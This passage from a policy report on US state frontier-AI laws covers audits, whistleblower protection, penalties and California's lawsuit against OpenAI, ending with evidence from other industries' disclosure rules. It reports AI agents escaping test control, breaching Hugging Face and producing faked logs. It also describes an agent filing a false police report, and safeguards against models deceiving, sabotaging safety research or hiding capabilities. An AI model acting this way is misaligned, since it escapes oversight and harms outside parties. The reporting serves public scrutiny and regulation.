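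An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The official digest of the enacted version includes no such presumption, so the main reward for hiring a verifier is a better reputation.

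AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which no unregistered person may sell or conduct a covered audit. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if another relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The registry will open a year after Illinois starts requiring audits, so the first Illinois auditors will probably work without it.

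Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees the two laws as a first step towards "more required or expected audits", CIO Dive reports. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction. The Assure Act, a California bill from December, would go further by placing third-party safety auditors in the major AI companies.

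The earliest audits may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, it also gives the public no legal right to read what the auditors find.

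### Can an auditor paid by the developer verify much?

Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1405 in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. They described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for the audits, no robust rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources for such complex work. The groups have members who would rather not be audited, but supporters of much stricter rules could make the same complaint. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from financial accounting, where such standards exist. An auditor has a strong incentive to be lenient if it has no agreed test to apply and is paid by a client who can replace it next year.

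Much of the Illinois audit requires no science of AI safety, so the complaint about standards is weaker than it looks. An auditor can establish from emails, minutes and test logs whether the company published a changed framework within 30 days, whether the required committee met before a launch, and whether the numbers in the transparency report match the lab's. Companies' frameworks are also clearest on these matters. Illinois does not ask auditors to judge whether a company's thresholds are safe, a task for which agreed standards would matter much more.

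Standards may also develop only once auditors have started work. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the way to learn what standards AI systems should meet was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to SB 53 in 2025, it delayed them until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow. Illinois gave developers 18 months from the governor's signature, which is tight for such a new industry, though few companies need auditors.

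The objection that developers pay their own auditors is harder to answer. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from buying a clean report outright, but the auditor still has a reason to please the company, because it wants next year's contract. Publishing the auditor's name, methods and conflicts of interest puts some of its reputation at risk, and AB 1405 will eventually put its registration at risk too. The engrossed Illinois act includes penalties for developers but none for careless auditors.

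One remedy is to fund evaluators through government or a pool, so that they do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic proposed this in a policy framework published in June 2026, which also suggests that the state explore licensing evaluators. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have a federal centre license verifiers, receive their findings and suspend those that break the rules. Large developers would have to retain a verifier twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require a yearly audit of large developers and ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier for roughly the five largest, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if the federal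 regime included independent audits.

The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between written policies and actual practice, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. This is some evidence that even an auditor paid by the company finds things it would rather not disclose. It also suggests that companies may route their most candid documents through lawyers, which would make them harder for auditors to obtain.

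An Illinois-style audit should therefore catch a company that lies about its procedures or skips them. It will do little about a company that follows lax procedures, and a careless reader may take "substantially complied" to mean that the model is safe.

### Reviews on the developer's terms

Until audits begin, outsiders can do most checks only at a developer's invitation. METR and Redwood Research's late-August investigation of the Hugging Face attack revealed the faked activity logs, which strengthen the case for reporting the attack to California. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated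 and fixed the problem.

The review therefore covered the models' behavior much more thoroughly than the company's. SB 53 mostly concerns the company's conduct, including whether it followed its framework and what it knew when it made public statements. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the researchers did a good job but that their report barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

Anthropic allowed a broader review but withheld much of the evidence from the public. METR (November 2026) used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible,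 but readers can't judge it without seeing the material. They have to rely on METR's judgment for the conclusion, which is stronger support than Anthropic's word alone but weaker than the data would be.

Reviewers sometimes contradict the developer that invited them, as METR did over Anthropic's early warning threshold. But a developer that expects an unwelcome finding can choose not to invite reviewers.

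Anthropic's June proposal would remove several of these limits. Evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. They would publish a review that also assessed whether the redactions were appropriate. Except to protect confidential information, the developer generally could not restrict what they wrote, including any concerns about its conduct during the review. Under those terms, OpenAI would have found it harder to exclude its response to the attack from review.

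### What employees can report

An engineer may know of problems that an auditor working from selected documents would miss, such as an alarming test result that managers left out of the summary. California law protects employees who report such problems, though the protection depends on their job and what they report.

California's general whistleblower statute covers all industries, so any employee of a developer can report a violation of law. SB 53 created new violations to report. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company misled the public about its framework, or hid a reportable incident, can now tell a government agency and has legal protection against retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI regards this expansion of what employees can report as SB 53's major success.

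SB 53 further protects "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can also report company activities that break no law, if they reasonably believe these pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and, oddly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Illinois copied most of the provision but added its emergency agency to the list.

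The whistleblower chapter does not make clear which employees it covers. It defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do, including thefts of model weights that lead only to loss of property. An information security engineer could therefore argue that they are covered because their job includes preventing such thefts. On a narrow reading, only the members of the safety team who handle catastrophic risks would qualify. Employees would have to guess which reading a court will adopt before deciding whether to speak up.

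An employee who claims to have been punished for a protected report has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can block the punishment while the case continues, and can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

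Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under this provision if the company identified and dismissed them.

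California's whistleblower protection covers employees but not contractors or outside evaluators, even though frontier developers often use contractors to attack their models and test their safety. The people who ran a test under contract may be the best placed to notice that a transparency report misstates it. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also applies to reports of danger, so an employee who expects an accident to kill 20 people is not protected for saying so unless the company has broken a law. New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of a serious danger to a single person. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.

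Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The record supports much of this. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have protected employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance. The San Francisco Public Press reports that opponents objected strongly to the early drafts and that legislators edited them heavily. Just after the bill passed, Senator Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved.

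Employees outside the safety team lost protection for warning about dangers that break no law, but they are still protected when they report a false statement or a breach of the developer's framework, so "illusion" is too strong a word. Those reports are the most useful for enforcing a disclosure law. Losing the other protection matters more for early warning, because the most worrying developments inside a company may be legal.

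The public cannot yet tell whether anyone has used these protections. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

### Who in the state reads the reports?

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require the office or the Attorney General to read the published frameworks or transparency reports, or to ask a developer how it reached a result. That may explain why the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee could not say whether companies were complying.

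The offices also have limited scope to act on what they read. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. It urges both state offices to acquire specialist expertise and work closely together. Without that expertise, an official can do little with a summary reporting that a model's sabotage risk is low.

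Expertise is scarce, and the companies compete for it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study with Singer and colleagues, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who also worked on the Carnegie study and co-led the state's own study of frontier AI, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie study, is at OpenAI. The Carnegie study lists a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem among the things California still needs.

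New York and Illinois can at least pay for expertise, because both will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running their laws. California's SB 53 charges developers no fee, so the money for any official assigned to read their frameworks will have to come from the ordinary state budget. Illinois also requires its emergency agency, from January 2029, to send the legislature and governor a yearly report with incident data, other information relevant to model safety and any changes to the act that it recommends.

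## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. The Act's penalty section, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four grounds: failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a false statement the Act bans, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation".

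The section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for those that ignore their duties. The section also allows only financial penalties, so the state can't use it to make a developer withdraw a model or stop a dangerous test.

### Penalties in the other jurisdictions

In New York, the Attorney General can sue over missed reports and false statements, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services deals with faulty filings. Private citizens can't sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same maximums but, like California, lets only its Attorney General enforce the law.

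Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act set fines ten times higher, starting at $10 million and rising to $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. California's legislators had already cut their own maximum fine tenfold.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it incorrect information or refuses it access to a model. It takes a company's commitments under the voluntary Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine, though breaking the Code is not an offence in itself.

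### What is one violation?

The state laws cap the fine for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safeguard, and the developer leaves it out of a model that stays on sale for 200 days. The developer also says in its transparency report, in a blog post and at a legislative hearing that it followed the framework. A court could count one violation, four, or more than 200. In California, the maximum fine could therefore be anywhere from $1 million to over $200 million.

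SB 53 doesn't define "violation", and its penalty section refers only to severity. Fortune's early coverage suggested that the total fine could depend on how long a company stayed out of compliance. Legislators who want a daily fine usually write one into the statute, so a court would probably hesitate to infer one. The state could respond that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. In New York and Illinois, it is also unclear whether a "later" violation must follow a court judgment or is simply the second in a series.

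### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

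According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities, and are separate from the filters that stop human hackers from misusing it. The concern is that a model with strong hacking skills could do a lot of damage if it also worked against its developer.

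OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require these safeguards, rather than claiming to have put them in place. In the safety report released with the model, it said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. It also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and so didn't meet the condition.

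Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the documents, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

If a sentence in a safety framework is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to read it in the developer's favour. Courts are usually reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an ambiguous rule, because people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. But OpenAI wrote this rule itself and could have asked its own staff what it meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A framework is neither a statute nor a contract, so a court could take either approach. Reading it against the developer seems better suited to SB 53, since otherwise a company could benefit from its own unclear writing.

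OpenAI's factual defence is harder to rebut. The company said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities because no direct test exists, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI couldn't prove the new one lacked the ability. But in a lawsuit the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the state probably doesn't have one either.

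The state's case would therefore depend mostly on the framework's wording. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, the state would need to prove only the model's category, its release date and that the safeguards were missing. If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would have to win a scientific argument about autonomy.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If OpenAI had broken its framework, that statement might be a second violation, as a false statement about compliance. But the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect the company, because its reading of its framework was at least arguable.

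Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the accusation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have removed most of the dispute by adding the words "in conjunction with" to the framework itself and publishing the new version with a justification.

The Attorney General's Office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no action over the release. It may have found no violation, may still be looking, or may have assigned its lawyers to more urgent work. Other developers can't tell whether California will let a company clarify its framework in the report on the model that benefits from the clarification.

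### The Attorney General's case over Hugging Face

Attorney General Rob Bonta took OpenAI to court in November over the Hugging Face attack. His office had announced a formal investigation about two months earlier. At the end of September it served the company with a subpoena and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta said at about the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

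The investigation reportedly rested on consumer protection law and on the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The lawsuit of 16 November also relies on older law. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public, even if no competitor is harmed. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe streets or clean water.

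Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, after removing the safeguards it puts on its public products. OpenAI had assured the public that such testing took place under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

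The older laws are more attractive to the state, even though those allegations sound very much like a case under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services had already said that the attack wasn't reportable, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would be awkward. SB 53's ban on false statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and a company's framework, so the state would have to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environment concerned harm on that scale. The Unfair Competition Law requires only that the assurances were likely to mislead.

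Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky activities with its models. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI develops models far more than anything in SB 53.

SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state can use older laws as well. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff use the breach of another statute as proof of an "unlawful" practice, so a breach of SB 53 could become part of an unfair-competition case. California's district attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Only the Attorney General can seek the fine under SB 53, and it is unclear whether a local prosecutor could get around that limit by suing for unfair competition.

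The restructuring agreement gives California Attorney General Bonta leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its rivals, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and his office oversees charities. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that after a year and a half of investigation his office had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". That phrase is at least as vague as anything in the safety frameworks, and a judge would struggle to say how much priority is enough. But it gives Bonta a reason to ask how OpenAI weighs safety against speed.

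The investigation has produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report such a count, because most of these events presumably fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident. But Bonta alleges that even under subpoena, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents and sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

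OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. Other developers have disclosed incidents too, which gives his first point some support. That does not excuse OpenAI legally, but a company that sees a rival sued partly on the basis of what the rival admitted may volunteer less next time. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI was holding information back.

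The nuisance claim might not succeed. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI can argue that a breach of one company's systems does not interfere with any right of the general public. Bonta argues that anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet now has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The claim fits the facts better than some earlier nuisance claims against makers of harmful products, because OpenAI is accused of conducting a dangerous activity.

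EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The smaller fine could still add up to more, because courts applying the Unfair Competition Law have counted violations by the number of misleading communications or of people misled. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million.

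### Does the fine outweigh an early release?

A company that thought only about money would compare the expected penalty with what it would gain by breaking the rule. The expected penalty is the chance that the state catches the company and wins, times the number of violations, times the fine for each. California's $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion a year.

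The gain is harder to estimate, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue skips a safeguard that its framework requires, releases its model a month early, and earns 1% more that month as a result. It gains about $16.7 million. The table shows how many violations, each punished with the maximum fine, would cancel that gain.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Violations needed if the state always wins | Violations needed if it wins one case in four |
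|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million each | 17 | 67 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million each | 7 | 23 |
| New York's earlier bill | $10 million, then $30 million each | 2 | 3 |
| European Union | 3% of turnover ($600 million) | 1 | 1 |

For the developer with $500 million in revenue, the same early release would bring in about $420,000. The fine for one violation would exceed that gain if the state were sure to win, and the expected fine for two would exceed it if the state had a one-in-four chance of winning. California's fine therefore deters the smallest of the large developers quite well and the biggest hardly at all. Under the European rule, about a 3% chance of a fine is enough to make the early release unprofitable on average for the company with $20 billion in revenue.

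The 1% is a guess, and revenue isn't profit. If running the model cost half the extra revenue, the maximum penalty for 9 violations in California would exceed the gain. If the model was the company's flagship and a rival was about to launch its own, the gain could easily be ten times larger. Counting each day as a separate violation would change the result more than either of these. A month without the safeguard would then be 30 violations, with a maximum penalty of $30 million. The early release would still pay unless the state had more than a 56% chance of winning.

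The state is also much more likely to catch a missing transparency report than an invented test result. Economists who study law enforcement generally recommend higher fines for offences that are harder to detect. SB 53 sets the same cap for both and adjusts the fine only for severity, so it deters developers from skipping a report more than from inventing results.

The calculation may still be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a company must either break its framework or delay its model. In most cases the company can loosen the framework first and then release the model lawfully, and few would knowingly break the framework instead. The fine then only has to exceed what the company would lose by publicly admitting that it loosened its rules, not the profit from an early release.

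This suggests that most violations of the framework duty will be careless ones, such as a forgotten test or an ambiguous clause that nobody checked before launch. The risk of a $1 million fine and a lawsuit is a decent reason to hire someone to check. But a company can't avoid a false-statement violation by editing its framework in advance. The state is also least likely to detect false statements, so a higher maximum fine would matter most for them.

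### Lawsuits under other laws

People who have no right to sue under SB 53 can still use a company's published framework or transparency report against it in court.

**Unfair competition.** Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if the practice cost them money or property. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it on 12 November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia Police Department. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit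 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Developers' candid warnings can therefore be used against them in court. Even so, a judge is unlikely to stop a whole industry at the request of four nonprofits, which may find it hard to show that they lost money.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, among other grounds. He alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, so it has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it goes further than SB 53 in whom it targets and what it seeks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*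 (2026) reports that the suit names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus disgorgement (handing over the profits of the wrongdoing). Disgorgement directly addresses the problem in the calculation above, because a company that must give back what it earned gains nothing by releasing early.

**Computer crime.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a California rule, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI says it didn't know. OpenAI calls the suit "completely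 without merit". The disclosure laws matter here mainly because they produce evidence, since a company that has described its models' hacking ability will find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

**Negligence.** Someone injured by a model could sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care. If the developer's safety framework had identified the danger and promised a precaution that the developer then skipped, the injured person could show that to the jury. A developer that had followed a sound framework could offer it as evidence of care. Breaking a company policy is not automatically negligent, but it would weaken the developer's defense.

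Breaking SB 53 could weigh more heavily against a developer in an injury lawsuit. California courts presume that a defendant who broke a statute was careless if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. The injured person would argue that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes. The developer would cite the legislature's finding that the Act is intended "to create more transparency", and argue that it protects the public's access to information, not their physical safety. The developer's argument looks fairly strong if it filed a report late, but weaker if it ignored its own safeguards.

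A less familiar claim is negligent undertaking, which applies when someone volunteers to protect other people and does it carelessly. A plaintiff has already brought this claim against OpenAI, alongside product liability and unfair competition claims, in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In principle, a company that publicly promises to monitor its agents has taken on that task, and could be liable if it monitors them badly and someone gets hurt. The more a company promises in its safety framework, the stronger such a claim would be, which gives companies another reason to write vaguely. All of these claims require an injury, though, and most breaches of a safety framework won't cause one.

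Securities law bars a company that sells shares to the public from misleading investors about anything that matters to them. The rule is strictest for the registration document that a company files before its shares are listed. If that document contains a material misstatement, investors who lose money can generally recover from the company even if the mistake was honest. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Securities damages also depend on how much investors lost, so for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they could be thousands of times SB 53's maximum fine.

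That may help explain why Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though another reason may be that METR's review had just raised the question. Investors are an unreliable substitute for a regulator because they can sue over a false safety claim only if it affected the share price. Until somebody exposes it, a lie that speeds up a release may well raise the price.

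### Reputation

The evidence from 2026 suggests that customers, staff and investors react much more strongly to an incident than to a broken written promise. OpenAI disputed the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, Fortune changed its headline to reflect this, and OpenAI kept releasing models. Outsiders found it hard to judge a dispute about three words in a framework, and no official ever told them who was right.

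The Hugging Face attack had a victim, and it drew a much stronger reaction. Members of Congress demanded records, and OpenAI itself called for a stronger law. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reports. Developers may fear their staff's reaction most, because experienced researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor.

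An official finding against a company might carry some of the same weight, even with a small fine, but SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek such a finding only by suing. The Act gives no official an easier way to say publicly that a framework is incomplete or that a company has failed to follow it.

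## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries?

It is too early to know whether the state AI laws have made anyone safer, because the oldest has been in force for less than a year. But governments have required other industries to disclose information for decades, and economists have measured the effects of some of those rules. The evidence for the best-known success, restaurant grade cards, has not held up well.

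### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to require restaurants to display a letter grade in the window, and the first cards appeared in January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

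In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants through the introduction of hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They also compared hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness with admissions for other digestive illness, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, from 1995 to 1999. They concluded that the cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

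The hospital result mattered most because the scores were suspect. After the change, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest mark that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were overlooking the odd violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of the county's restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, but the grades alone can't show how much cleaner the kitchens were.

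Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that have adopted restaurant grades since the study came out. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates they traced. Ho and colleagues had also relied on it when designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the rest of King County. They re-examined it after finding that hospital admissions there varied too much for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% effect.

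They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the south of the state, peaked around 1994, and apparently came mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Cases were therefore already falling when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

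When Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles, it showed the same benefit there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The model also used a single trend for food-related and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and used southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect went from a drop of about a quarter to almost exactly zero.

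In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with northern and central California, but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Any such spillover should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but illness fell by the same amount across the region at once. The outbreak seems a much better explanation for the decline.

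*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader et al., 2020) describes a trial in which King County introduced restaurant ratings in stages and in random order, so that places still waiting for ratings served as a comparison. The ratings had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food, though they may have led the public to report slightly more problems.

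Other evidence suggests that restaurant grades reduce illness. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) covers a study that attributes a fall in cases to the city's grades. Food Safety Magazine describes a survey in which agencies that graded their inspections reported 61% fewer outbreaks on average than agencies that did not. But health departments that grade restaurants may differ from others in many ways, and only the randomised trial rules out those differences as the explanation.

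Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which may well be right. If they are, the cards changed the scores inspectors recorded and where people spent their money, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required industrial plants to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year. Although the inventory does not require plants to cut their releases, reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and policymakers declared the program a great success.

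It is unclear how much of that fall the inventory caused. Plants usually estimated their releases from engineering calculations instead of measuring them, and early surveys found that many reported reductions combined real cuts with changes that existed only on paper. Governments were also regulating other pollutants from the same plants.

An economist at Brandeis University tried to separate these causes for petroleum refineries in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. Earlier studies had suggested that investors sold shares in polluting companies when the figures came out, but with a corrected method the reaction for petroleum companies was not significant. The economist concluded that people had overestimated the effect of the inventory and underestimated that of conventional limits on other pollutants. If reporting did make refineries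 cleaner, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data.

*Information Disclosure Policy* compares what different states did with the figures, and its results support that explanation. Where states merely spread the data, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals but the health risk barely changed. The risk fell significantly where states processed the data. The inventory counts pounds without regard to toxicity, so someone has to convert the pounds into health risk. Otherwise, a plant can improve its total by cutting a heavy but fairly harmless chemical while leaving a small, dangerous release alone.

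Homebuyers reacted to the raw pollution figures in the US Toxics Release Inventory. When the government added fossil fuel power plants and several other industries to the inventory in 1998, reported pollution jumped, and *Toxic Assets* (2012) links this to a 2% to 3% fall in median house prices in the affected areas. But homeowners bore that loss, and it affected the plants only if those homeowners could put pressure on them.

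### Rules that make companies write their own plans

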